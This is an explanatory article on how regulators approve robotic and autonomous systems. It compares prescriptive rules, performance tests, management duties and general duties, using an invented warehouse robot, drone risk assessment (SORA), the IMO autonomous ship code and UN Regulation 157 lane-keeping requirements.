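# Regulating robotic and autonomous systems: prescriptive rules, standards, safety cases and accreditation

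## Robotic and autonomous systems and the ways they are approved

A robotic and autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses among possible actions and carries them out physically, with limited or no human control. Examples include driverless cars, drones that inspect mines, robots that carry goods around warehouses and some medical devices that deliver drugs. Such machines can hurt people, so in most industries they need approval, a judgement that they are safe enough, before they are sold or used. The maker, an outside assessor or a government office makes this judgement, depending on the industry and the country. It may be based on a list of required features, a published technical standard, or a written argument from the maker that the machine is safe.

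### Sensing, deciding and acting

A machine of this kind runs a loop, usually many times a second. Sensors such as cameras and laser scanners take measurements, and software uses them to estimate what is nearby, such as a wall or a moving object. A planner chooses the next action based on that estimate and the task, and motors carry it out. The loop then repeats with new measurements from the machine's new position. Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, divides this loop into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Separating understanding from deciding is useful because a planner can work correctly and still choose a dangerous action if the estimate is wrong. For example, if the software has labelled a person as a pillar, a planner that slows down for people will drive past her at full speed.

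The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot in its robotics vocabulary as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them (ISO, 2021). The draft of the next edition, which ISO has sent to its members for comment, keeps that wording (ISO, 2025). The draft also distinguishes three things that people conflate in everyday speech.

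Under remote control, or teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the machine's motion in real time, as in bomb disposal. An automated machine executes a programmed task. The usual warehouse example is the automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that follows a path set by markers or external commands. If a box blocks the path, a simple one stops until somebody moves it. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. An autonomous truck would find a way around the box. ISO treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and assessors can grade it by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. One machine can also combine modes. For example, a person may steer while the software overrides the steering to avoid a collision, so an approval has to specify the mode it covers.

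### An invented example: the warehouse robot

One invented example, with invented numbers, appears throughout. A battery-powered mobile robot carries goods from shelves to packing stations, along aisles where workers also walk. It weighs 300 kg loaded and has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. At that speed it has about 340 joules of kinetic energy, four times as much as a 75 kg person walking beside it.

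The robot has two devices that respond to people, a person detector and a laser scanner. The detector feeds camera images to a neural network trained on labelled pictures, and the planner uses the network's output to slow the robot or steer it around anyone detected. The scanner sweeps a beam in a horizontal plane near the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. When anything comes within a set distance, the scanner cuts the drive and applies the brakes. It has its own circuit and takes no input from the detector or the planner, so a wrong estimate elsewhere in the robot cannot prevent the stop. It does not distinguish people from objects, so it also stops the robot for a pallet. In ISO's terms, the scanner triggers a protective stop, an interruption that keeps the program ready for a restart. This function is "safety-rated", meaning that somebody has prescribed it and specified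 how well it must perform, while the person detector has no such rating.

The learned detector affects safety as well as efficiency, even when the scanner works properly. Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. From top speed it needs about a metre to stop, so a worker who steps out from between two racks half a metre ahead is already too close when the scanner first detects her. At a third of that speed, the robot would stop in under 20 centimetres. Whether it has slowed down in time depends on the higher-mounted camera detecting her through the open shelving.

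In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a real design that uses the same division. It is a robot for routine inspections in a nuclear facility, with a control system and a safety system that run in parallel and must be physically separate and independent. They note that the nuclear industry has made little use of AI so far because developers struggle to demonstrate that it is safe for a specific operation.

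In Europe the warehouse robot would fall under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the machinery law that replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation classes such a robot as "autonomous mobile machinery", which in its autonomous mode performs all its essential safety functions within its area without an operator's constant involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, the maker must confine the machine to an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, fit devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both. A robot that shares aisles with workers cannot rely on an enclosure, so it needs the detection devices. Where relevant, a human supervisor also watches from a distance and can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.

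### Hazard, risk and the limits of use

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for people who draft standards, defines the basic vocabulary of safety. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a 300 kg mass in motion. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can then avoid or limit the harm. A warehouse manager who keeps pedestrians out of the aisles at night, for example, lowers the risk by reducing exposure, without changing the robot.

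Under these definitions, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level a society accepts in a given context based on its current values. Measuring the robot cannot establish that level. ISO/IEC also warns that the public tends to understand "safe" as protected from all hazards, and advises drafters to avoid using "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". European Union machinery law defines a hazard more narrowly, as a potential source of injury or damage to health, without mentioning property. A robot that could damage only boxes would therefore present a hazard under the ISO/IEC guide but not under the EU definition.

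Every judgement about risk assumes some conditions of use. The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, including the place, the weather, the speed and the people present. Engineers of automated vehicles call it the operational design domain. For the warehouse robot, it might be one named building with a dry level floor, normal lighting, speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, and trained adult workers on foot. ISO's older notion of "normal operating conditions" suits a robot arm behind a fence. It covers such things as temperature, humidity and an unstable electricity supply, but includes little about people.

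A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. The person detector is a learned component and also a frozen model, which means its parameters do not change in use. Freezing guarantees that the same picture always gets the same answer, provided the rest of the software does not change either. It gives no assurance about how the detector will handle pictures unlike any the developers collected.

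### Who does what

Lawmakers decide what a product must achieve, and standards bodies fill in the detail. European machinery law sets "essential health and safety requirements", which are mandatory and mostly broad. For example, a reasonably foreseeable human error must not lead to a hazardous situation. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the technical details come mainly from harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write.

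The manufacturer has the heaviest duties. It must assess the risks, design out hazards where it can, add protective measures against those that remain, and tell users about any remaining risk. It then affixes the CE marking to indicate that the machine meets the requirements. The EU also counts a firm that builds a machine for its own use as a manufacturer, so a warehouse company that assembles its own robots has the same duties as a company that sells them.

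A regulator applies the law, and in some industries it must approve a product before it can be sold. Under European machinery law, public authorities mostly act after a product is on sale, as market surveillance authorities that can demand evidence from the maker.

Assessors check whether a product, process or organisation meets the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies them by their interest in the result. A first-party assessor is the provider itself, or anyone acting on the provider's behalf and under its control. An outside consultant who audits a robot maker on the maker's behalf and under its control is therefore a first party. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC includes both buyers and the regulators who protect consumers and the public in this group. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user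 interest in the product. In the European Union, a notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated for third-party work under a particular law. An accreditation body recognises assessors as competent.

The names for the resulting decisions cause more confusion than the roles do. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international forum of accreditation bodies, formally defines certification as a third-party attestation about products, processes, systems or persons. "Self-certification" is therefore a common term but strictly a contradiction. "Accreditation" is more confusing because it has two established meanings. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC meaning, a third-party attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in specific assessment activities. NIST, the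 US standards institute, records another meaning from national security computing, in which a designated official formally declares that an information system may operate at an acceptable level of risk.

| Term | Who decides | What it would mean for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The manufacturer | The maker declares that its robot meets the requirements |
| Third-party certification | An independent assessor | An outside body attests that the robot, or its scanner, meets them |
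| Type approval | A government authority | The authority approves the design before any unit goes on sale |
| Accreditation of an assessor | An accreditation body | The laboratory that tests the scanner is competent to do so |
| Accreditation of a system | A designated official | A defence ministry permits the robot to operate in its own depot |

In the ISO/IEC sense, accreditation applies to the bodies that assess robots, not to the robots themselves. If a sales brochure offers an "accredited robot", the term is either meant in the defence sense or misused.

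### Why one test before sale no longer settles the matter

Aircraft propellers show the older style of approval at its best. Smith (2022) explains in *Inside the Pyramid* that propeller makers work from a well-defined list of hazardous effects and show that no component failure will lead to one of them. Road vehicles have faced a similarly clear test, in which an examiner takes a vehicle from the production line, measures its braking distance against the required figure and records a pass or a fail. Monitoring and recalls have always followed the test, but buyers could still learn a great deal from a pass.

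It did so because the specification covered what mattered, untested cases behaved much like tested ones, and driving on the road resembled driving on the test track. Smith, a systems architect who was also a fellow of a University of York research programme on autonomy, identifies three features of autonomous systems that strain this arrangement, each by undermining one of those conditions.

Autonomous systems take over decisions that people used to make. Infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient's blood, used to keep within pre-set limits while a clinician judged whether a requested dose was dangerous. Some are now starting to make that judgement themselves. But a test can only check what somebody has written down, and nobody wrote down everything the clinician contributed. Warehouse forklifts raise the same problem. A driver notices that a colleague is limping, or that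 a child has wandered in from the loading bay, and no forklift specification mentions either because the driver was there to notice. A driverless forklift can therefore pass every test based on the old specification and still miss these hazards.

A learned detector's behaviour comes from data, so its test results do not generalise as reliably as those of a braking test. Because the physics of braking is smooth, a car that stops in time from 100 km/h will also stop in time from 90. A detector that finds a thousand workers in high-visibility vests may still miss one in a hooded coat, and an examiner cannot find out why by reading its program. Smith adds that uncertainty and bias can enter at many points in development. Engineers usually manage complexity by breaking a system into parts and testing each against a tight specification, but no one can write one for the crucial part of this system,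 because it would need a complete definition of what a person looks like.

Robotic and autonomous systems often work in open environments, where not every situation can be anticipated. A patient may be connected to several pumps and treated by several clinicians at once, a combination that the data for any one pump does not cover. Automated lane keeping has no list of hazards like the propeller maker's, because its hazards arise from how the car's components interact with each other and with traffic. Even good simulations can mislead. Farrell and colleagues describe a project to build a robotic arm for catching space debris, in which requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

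Smith supports this diagnosis with examples rather than systematic data. The most striking is that the United States recorded 56,000 incidents with infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, including injuries and deaths. The Food and Drug Administration responded by suggesting software validation and explicit safety arguments, and by consulting makers earlier in design. Without the number of infusions, the count can't be converted to a rate, and the incidents happened before pumps had the functions for judging doses that worry Smith. The figure is evidence that complex software strained the old regime before autonomy arrived.

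The survey by Farrell and colleagues suggests that machine learning is only part of the problem. They compare eleven autonomous systems, from mine drones to a household assistant. Machine learning is not central to eight of them, yet all eleven have open problems in assurance. The organisers chose these cases to provoke discussion, so the sample is not neutral. Still, banning learned components would probably not allow a regulator to return to the old test, because the systems would still work without a human operator and in an open environment.

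Pass-or-fail tests are still useful for some parts of a robot. An examiner can measure the warehouse robot's brakes and the scanner's reaction time in the usual way. Narrowing the operating domain also restores some predictability. The enclosed zone in European machinery law is the extreme case, and it prevents anyone from working alongside the machine. For the robot as a whole, Smith treats tests as one kind of evidence within a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

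He also describes approval as crossing a threshold of acceptable risk, and a system can slip back across it. An accident may expose a false assumption, the owner may move the machine somewhere new, or someone may connect it to other systems whose timing differs from what its designers expected. If the warehouse installs taller racks and a second maker's robots six months after approval, the first robot's risk changes even though its software and brakes do not. With older products, regulators could often wait years before revisiting such a judgement, but Smith expects that some of these slips in autonomous systems will need correction closer to real time.

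## Choosing a regulatory approach and judging whether it fits

A regulator who can no longer rely on one test before sale has to decide what to require instead. The usual labels describe the options poorly. People tend to use "prescriptive" as a criticism and "performance-based" as praise, and some regulators call rules "performance-based" even when they set no level of performance. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, proposed clearer categories of regulation for high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling.

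### Four designs for one robot

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* rests on two distinctions. A means-based rule commands an action, such as fitting a particular valve, while an ends-based rule commands a result and leaves the action to the firm. Separately, a micro-level rule targets one cause of a problem, while a macro-level rule targets the problem itself. For the warehouse robot, the problem is injury to workers, and one of its causes is a robot that cannot stop in time. The combinations give four designs, here with invented rules:

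| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Prescriptive rule: fit a laser scanner that cuts the drive when anything comes within 1.2 metres | Performance test: from top speed, stop before touching a dummy placed 1.2 metres ahead |
| Macro | Management duty: find the ways the robot could injure a worker, control them, and review the plan after every near miss | General duty: do not let the robot injure anyone |

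An inspector can check compliance with the prescriptive rule in minutes. But a robot with worn brakes also satisfies the rule, and a maker with a better sensor needs a waiver to install it. The performance test would detect the worn brakes and allow the new sensor, provided somebody can run the test reliably and at a reasonable cost.

Neither micro-level rule covers a worker who steps out from between two racks half a metre ahead of the robot. She is inside its stopping distance, so the robot can comply with both rules and still hit her. Because a micro-level rule covers only the cause its drafters had in mind, regulators usually issue such rules in bundles. US vehicle safety standards, for example, contain hundreds of separate requirements for things such as lights, brakes and stability.

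A management duty requires the maker to look for cases like the gap between the racks. It is still a rule about means, because the maker must carry out this analysis, although it chooses the resulting precautions itself. The National Academies loosely place safety-case regulation in the same category. The main drawback is that the maker needs people who can do the analysis and the regulator needs people who can judge it.

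General duties specify the result that firms must achieve. US law, for example, requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Such a duty works mostly through penalties after something has gone wrong. Firms may discount those penalties because they don't expect an accident, or because bankruptcy would limit what they pay.

### Five questions, in order

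A regulator still has to choose which of the four designs suits a given hazard. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the British government, lists eleven factors that affect the choice and reports that studies rarely find one approach better outright. Decker does not rank the factors, but a regulator can arrange them as a series of questions so that each answer narrows the options. It helps to go through them separately for each hazard, because the same machine can present one hazard that engineers understand fully and another that nobody does.

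1. How bad could the harm be, and would the threat of a penalty prevent it? One batch of contaminated food can do more damage than its producer could ever pay for. In such cases the regulator has to act before the harm, and a general duty can only be a backstop.
2. Does the regulator know a remedy that works on nearly every machine and will not soon be out of date? If so, a prescriptive rule is attractive. The regulator pays for drafting it once and saves effort every time the same situation recurs. If machines differ widely or change quickly, the rule will forbid some good designs and permit some bad ones.
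3. If nobody can name the remedy, can somebody measure the result before anyone is hurt? If so, a performance test fits. Fire engineers show how hard this can be, since they judge buildings against hypothetical fires and struggle to predict how people will react.
4. If neither is possible, can the firms find and control their own risks? A management duty gives this work to the people who know the machine best. Small firms may not have the staff for it, and Decker reports that under flexible rules they tend to do too much or too little, or to hire consultants.
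5. Can the regulator judge what the firms produce? Its staff must be able to tell a sound analysis from a merely plausible one, and must be willing to accept more than one answer.

If the answer to either of the last two questions is no, the regulator can still narrow the operating domain until a prescriptive rule or a test is enough.

Decker takes most of the factors from theory rather than observation. He also says that "simple" and "slow-moving" are hard to apply because most industries contain firms of different sizes doing different things. Two competent regulators could therefore work through the same questions and reach different conclusions, but they would know which answer they disagreed about.

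### The warehouse robot and a crewless ship

The worst likely accident with the warehouse robot is the death or serious injury of one worker. A large operator could pay the compensation, but a small firm that assembles its own robots might go bankrupt before paying it, so a general duty is not enough. The physics of braking is well understood, and thousands of similar robots need the same emergency stop function, so a regulator can require a protective stop and then test how quickly it works.

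For the person detector, however, no regulator knows which neural network design will recognise a worker in a hooded coat, and any design written into a rule might be obsolete within a year. A test on a fixed set of pictures would be useful, but the result would depend on who chose the pictures. The remaining option is a management duty, which requires the maker to show how it looked for the detector's failures and what protects workers when the detector fails.

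The small firm that builds its own robots may be unable to do that analysis. The regulator could offer it a simple rule as an alternative, such as a limit of 0.5 metres per second wherever people can step out from between racks. At that speed the scanner alone could stop the robot in time, so the case for safety would depend much less on the detector. Decker reports that Britain's former financial regulator gave firms a similar choice between following set rules and showing that another method achieved the same goal. The known danger is that a firm looks for loopholes in the rules and appeals to the goal only when challenged.

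For a crewless cargo ship, the answers are almost the opposite. A collision could kill the crew of another vessel and pollute a coast, so waiting for harm before acting is unacceptable. Such ships are few and varied, so no standard remedy exists. Engineers can test whether the ship's sensors detect a buoy, but they cannot test every combination of storm, fire and lost radio link. However, most builders and operators are substantial firms with their own engineers. These answers suggest regulating through stated goals and management duties, with prescriptive rules where older practice still applies.

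The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes shipping rules, took a similar approach in May 2026, when it adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. Its earlier rules were written for ships with at least a minimum crew on board. The code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), supplements those rules and applies where a government considers compliance with them impracticable or insufficient. Its final part sets goals and functional requirements for areas such as navigation, connectivity and fire protection.

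IMO describes the earlier parts as prescriptive, but they include chapters on risk assessment and safety management, which the National Academies would class as management duties. The labels are therefore unreliable, even in a text that took years to negotiate.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). IMO plans to gather experience with it, adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring that version into force in January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group had no time in May to discuss how governments should collect the experience, so it left the question for the committee's December session. The code is evidence that a field used to prescriptive rules can accept goal-based ones, but its effect on ship safety can't be judged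 until governments report results.

### Scaling requirements to risk: the drone method

Choosing a design still leaves open how much to demand. A drone that photographs a field and one that carries parcels over a city should not need the same proof. Aviation authorities handle this with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, which a group of national regulators called JARUS publishes. JARUS's *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) places each operation in one of six levels and sets safety objectives for each. The method has ten steps:

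1. The operator describes the planned flights, including the aircraft, the place, the crew and the procedures.
2. It finds the ground risk class, a number that rises with the drone's size and speed and with the density of people below.
3. It subtracts points for measures that protect those people.
4. It finds the air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how often the drone would meet other aircraft.
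5. It may lower that class by changing where or when it flies.
6. It shows how the drone will avoid any aircraft it does meet, to a standard that depends on the remaining air risk.
7. It looks up the two classes in a table, which gives a level from I to VI.
8. It shows that the drone will stay inside its planned area, with stricter demands if the neighbouring area is riskier.
9. It meets a list of safety objectives on such things as design, maintenance and training, each to the strength that its level requires.
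10. It assembles the evidence and submits it to the authority.

Operators usually go through the steps more than once. Traficom, the Finnish transport authority, explains that an operator may discover along the way that it needs further precautions, and then has to revise its original description.

Suppose a small drone that inspects roofs in a suburb starts in ground class 4. The online calculator of CAA Norway, the country's aviation authority, lowers the class by one for sheltering, because the drone is too light to break through a roof and stays away from large outdoor crowds. A parachute that softens the drone's impact lowers the class by one more if the operator can support the claim to a medium standard. The final ground class is then 2. In airspace where the drone would almost never meet another aircraft, the operation is at level I, the lowest. The same flight is at level IV if the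 rate of encounters is medium, and at level VI, which has the heaviest requirements in the method, if the rate is high.

Points also depend on a measure's robustness, which covers both how much it helps and how well the operator can prove it. Limits on where and when the drone flies earn one point at medium robustness and two at high robustness. Posting someone to watch the ground never earns more than one. The authority can choose an outside body to check the operator's evidence, according to slides for operators from EASA (2023), the EU's aviation safety agency.

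In the National Academies' terms, SORA begins as a management duty and produces a tailored set of specific requirements. It works as well as it does because a drone can hurt strangers in only two main ways, by falling on them or by hitting an aircraft, and both have measurable proxies. A regulator could build a similar scale for warehouse robots from their mass, speed and the number of people in the aisles. But none of those numbers would reflect a detector's failure to recognise people in hooded coats, so the safety objectives at the end of the process would have to address it.

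Errors also carry through the method. An operator that underestimates the number of people below will arrive at too low a level and prove less than it should, even if all its paperwork is in order. The method does not cover the highest-risk flights over dense crowds, according to EU Drone Port's *SORA 2.5*, a guide from a trade site.

### What researchers know about the designs

Few researchers have tested whether one regulatory design works better than another. Decker found little systematic work when he finished his review in 2015, and the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* says that claims about advantages and disadvantages are "too often anecdotal". The existing research comes from fields other than robotics.

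The best evidence for management duties concerns toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to review their processes and draw up plans for reducing risk, without telling them what the plans should contain. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Those under such laws cut their total toxic releases by more than the rest, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted their programmes and also found effects, including a significant one from a 1990 federal law.

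This is evidence that compulsory planning can change what firms do. But Bennear compared plants that had to plan with plants that did not, so her result does not show that planning works better than a prescriptive rule would have. Progress would also be harder to measure for robots. Factories release chemicals every year, by the pound, but a robot fleet may run for years between serious injuries, so a planning law for robots could fail for a long time before anyone noticed.

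New Zealand's "leaky buildings" are the standard warning about performance-based rules. Until 1991, builders followed many detailed codes, which were so complex that inspectors chose which provisions to enforce. A new law replaced the codes with broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let either local authorities or private certifiers approve the work. In the mid-1990s, moisture began to rot the structure of new houses. Decker cites estimates that 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of $11.3 billion.

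The failure had several causes. Builders adopted cheap methods that nobody had tested for durability. Private certification was weak, and some local authorities were lenient with developers to attract them. A government review in 2002 found the objectives incomplete and not detailed enough. Mediterranean-style houses with plaster finishes also became popular at the same time, so some leaks would probably have happened under the old codes too. Peter May, the political scientist whose account Decker follows, thinks prescriptive codes would not have prevented the problem but would have exposed it before it became a crisis.

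This can fairly be called a failure of performance-based regulation, but the most useful lesson is that a performance test needs a performance somebody can measure. An inspector could not measure on the day of approval whether a wall would stay dry for twenty years. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) points out that a binding goal too vague to measure works much like liability after the event. On that reading, New Zealand replaced detailed rules with something close to a general duty, then relied on certifiers as if they had a test to apply. A law that only required robots to be "safe around people" would repeat the mistake.

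Detailed rules can fail as well. Decker reports John Braithwaite's comparison of nursing homes in Australia and the United States. Australia moved to 31 broad outcome standards in 1988, while most US states applied more than a thousand rules. Braithwaite judged that the Australian system worked better, partly because nobody can define a homelike environment in a checklist. The cases do not favour either rules or goals in general. They suggest that a rule fails when it is a substitute for something its drafters couldn't describe, and that a goal fails when nobody can check in time whether it has been met.

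### The case for management duties, and three objections

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, make the fullest recent argument for one of the four designs in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They argue that governments should regulate artificial intelligence mainly through management duties. They compare these duties to a leash, which allows movement but needs a person holding the other end, whereas a guardrail is a fixed barrier that works only where the route is known in advance.

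Coglianese and Crum's main premise is that AI systems vary in design, training and use, and in the harms they cause. Regulators also know less about these systems than the firms that build them, so they cannot write rules that cover all of them. Even a sensible-looking rule can fail, as when a system barred from using race as an input picks up the same pattern from postcodes. Coglianese and Crum would instead require each firm to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, act on the results and repeat the cycle, with outside audits. They give the example of the test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her consistently. They suggest that an outside review of the firm's safety plan might have led to more testing at night.

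The premise is weaker for most robots than for a chatbot. The warehouse robot does one job in one building, and its maker can list most of what it will encounter there. Coglianese and Crum accept this for narrow uses. In a footnote they say that an AI-assisted braking system can reasonably be held to the same test as any other brakes, and they allow specific rules alongside management duties wherever the right practice is obvious. Their argument therefore applies most to the robot's learned detector and very little to its emergency stop. It would apply to more of the machine if the maker sold the same robot for use in hospitals, in shops and on pavements.

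Critics of flexible regulation object that a duty to manage risk is too vague to obey or enforce. From 1995 to 1998, for example, Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. According to the study that Decker cites, local drivers hardly changed their behaviour, but some visitors drove faster and more recklessly, drivers argued with police at the roadside, and contested cases piled up in the courts.

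A management duty can avoid much of this, because a regulator can specify the process even when it can't specify the product. It is a question of fact whether a maker tested its detector in poor light, recorded the misses and changed something afterwards. British workplace safety law adds official codes of practice, and an employer that departs from one has to justify its own method. The codes make the duty less vague but leave firms somewhat less free, since cautious firms tend to treat such guidance as binding. It is still unclear how much analysis is enough, and neither article settles that.

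The more serious objection is that a firm can write an excellent plan, file it and carry on as before. Coglianese and Crum concede that companies may merely "go through the motions", and propose auditing in response. Bennear's results are somewhat reassuring, since plans that firms ignored would not have reduced releases. But the factories she studied had to report a figure each year. Where no such figure exists, the auditor has to inspect the machine as well as the plan. For the warehouse robot, that means visiting the warehouse, comparing the racks with those in the hazard analysis, and asking for the log of near misses.

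The argument is weakest on accountability. If the maker followed every step and the auditor approved the plan, nobody has breached the management duty, even if the robot still crushed someone's foot. In New Zealand, responsibility passed to an industry that guaranteed nothing and to certifiers who lacked strong professional norms. The obvious remedy is to keep a general duty or ordinary liability in force, so that following the process is never a complete defence. Coglianese and Crum want to include liability, but they write much less about who is responsible for a well-managed failure than about how to manage. A regulator that adopts their model should settle that question in the law itself before an accident happens.

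With those repairs, management duties look like the right main tool for the parts of a robot that nobody can specify. The case for replacing stopping tests or speed limits with them is weak, and Coglianese and Crum do not really argue for it.

### Existing regulators or a new one

One view is that these powers should go to the bodies that already regulate ships, cars, medical devices and factories, which would absorb autonomy into their existing rules. They know the hazards, have inspectors, and have already decided how much risk to tolerate. A missed detection has different consequences in a warehouse, where the robot can simply stop, than in an operating theatre, where stopping may be dangerous. Coglianese and Crum lean this way in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, arguing that no single law or regulator can cover AI and that established agencies, standards bodies and firms all have to contribute.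 IMO's code and UN Regulation 185 for automated driving follow this model.

The case for a cross-sector law or a new regulator starts from what robots in different sectors have in common. Judging whether a neural network detects people reliably takes much the same skill in a hospital as in a warehouse. Few people have that skill, and if every agency competes for them, most agencies will go without. Makers also have to duplicate work when one robot needs approval under several regimes with different definitions. Some machines don't fit within any one agency's remit. Workplace, road and consumer law each apply in part to a delivery robot that leaves a warehouse, crosses a pavement and enters a block of flats.

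Making rules sector by sector can also be slow. The code for autonomous ships took nearly a decade of discussion, legal work and trials, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), and the binding version is still years away. If every sector takes that long, many robots will operate for years under rules that assume a human operator. The EU has gone further towards a single law across sectors. Its AI Act requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems in many industries, although the EU revised how the Act applies to machinery in 2026.

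A general law can require a process, but it cannot specify how close a 300 kg robot may come to a person. Someone who knows warehouses still has to decide that, which is a strong reason to leave approval with sector regulators where they exist. The shortage of expertise is a reason for these regulators to share specialists, which does not require a new approving authority. This arrangement works less well for machines that no existing regime covers. For those, a general law with a named regulator seems better than waiting for existing agencies to agree on who is responsible.

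### Signs that the choice was wrong

Regulators seldom learn quickly that they chose a poor approach, because it can produce good compliance records for years. The clearest sign is that compliance rises but safety does not. In Illinois, inspectors counted the pictures on nursing-home walls, presumably to check that the place felt like home, so staff taped magazine pages above the beds before each inspection. Staff elsewhere wheeled sleeping residents into activity rooms to improve the attendance figures. A robot fleet would show the same problem if every scanner passed its yearly test while the number of near misses in the aisles stayed the same.

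A regulator can see that gap only if it collects data other than compliance records. The National Academies suggest tracking precursors such as near misses, but caution that these may not predict major accidents closely enough to serve as enforceable limits. For the warehouse, a count of emergency stops triggered by people would be a start, though a drop in the count could mean either that the aisles are safer or that a scanner is dirty.

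Frequent waivers suggest that a rule is out of date. If one maker asks for an exception, its design may be unusual. If most new models need one, the rule describes an older generation of machines, and officials are deciding the real requirements case by case, usually out of public view. Selective enforcement is a less visible sign of the same problem. New Zealand's building inspectors had been choosing which codes to apply long before the law changed, and one American nursing-home inspector admitted to using about a tenth of the rules repeatedly. Goal-based rules can also become prescriptive. If every firm submits the same analysis, copied from the official guidance, that guidance has become a prescriptive rule without the regulator having checked whether it is a good one.

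The worst sign is that nobody can describe a breach that could be found before somebody is hurt. A regulator can check for this when drafting the rule by asking an inspector what she would look at on a visit and what finding would make her stop the machine. She can use a tape measure and a dummy to test whether a scanner cuts the drive at 1.2 metres, and she can check a duty to review near misses by reading the log and looking at the changes that followed. If the rule requires only that the robot be safe, she will have no way to identify a breach until an accident has been reported.

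## Writing prescriptive rules for autonomous machines

Prescriptive rules, in the broad sense, include fixed pass marks in tests as well as compulsory parts such as scanners. An inspector can test a warehouse robot's scanner with a tape measure and a dummy because whoever chose the stopping distance has already made the hard decisions, including how much risk to accept.

### The parts of a rule

A hypothetical rule might require any mobile robot heavier than 100 kg that shares aisles with people on foot to stop within 1.2 metres from top speed in three out of three runs on dry concrete, and ban the sale of any that fails. The rule has a subject (mobile robots over 100 kg), a condition (sharing aisles with people on foot), a measured limit (1.2 metres), a test (three runs on dry concrete) and a consequence (a ban on sale).

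The test conditions written into a rule matter as much as the limit. With the braking figures used earlier, the robot stops in about 1.05 metres and passes. It would need 1.8 metres on a wet floor that halved its braking force, but it would still be legal because the rule covers only dry concrete.

In return for this narrowness, everyone knows what the rule requires. The maker can run the test before it pays for production, the inspector needs no training in software, and a start-up must meet the same limit as a multinational. This certainty matters particularly in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and no authority approves the design before sale. Jonathan Morrison heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the US vehicle standards. In an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking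 Push* (2026), he said he wanted a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

### Lane keeping under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 applies this method to automated lane keeping. The driver switches on a system that steers the car and controls its speed for long periods, and that hands control back when necessary. The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A government authority approves the vehicle type, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval.

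The 2023 version of *UN Regulation No. 157* sets a top speed of 130 km/h. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself when the driver fails to respond to a request to take over. For speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation also sets a minimum distance to the vehicle in front, which at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds of travel, or 26.7 metres. Above 60 km/h, national rules on following distance apply.

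The most detailed requirement deals with another vehicle that cuts in ahead at a lower speed. The automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds a threshold:

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, and the time to collision is the gap divided by v, measured when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. If the automated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds, the gap shrinks by 0.35v during the delay and by a further v²/12 before the speeds match. Adding the two distances and dividing by v gives the threshold.

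| Speed difference | Threshold | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 36 km/h | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 72 km/h | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a van cuts in at 24 km/h. If the gap is 13 metres, the car must avoid the van. This requirement does not apply if the gap is 11 metres, if the van brakes while cutting in, or if its sideways movement was visible for less than 0.72 seconds beforehand.

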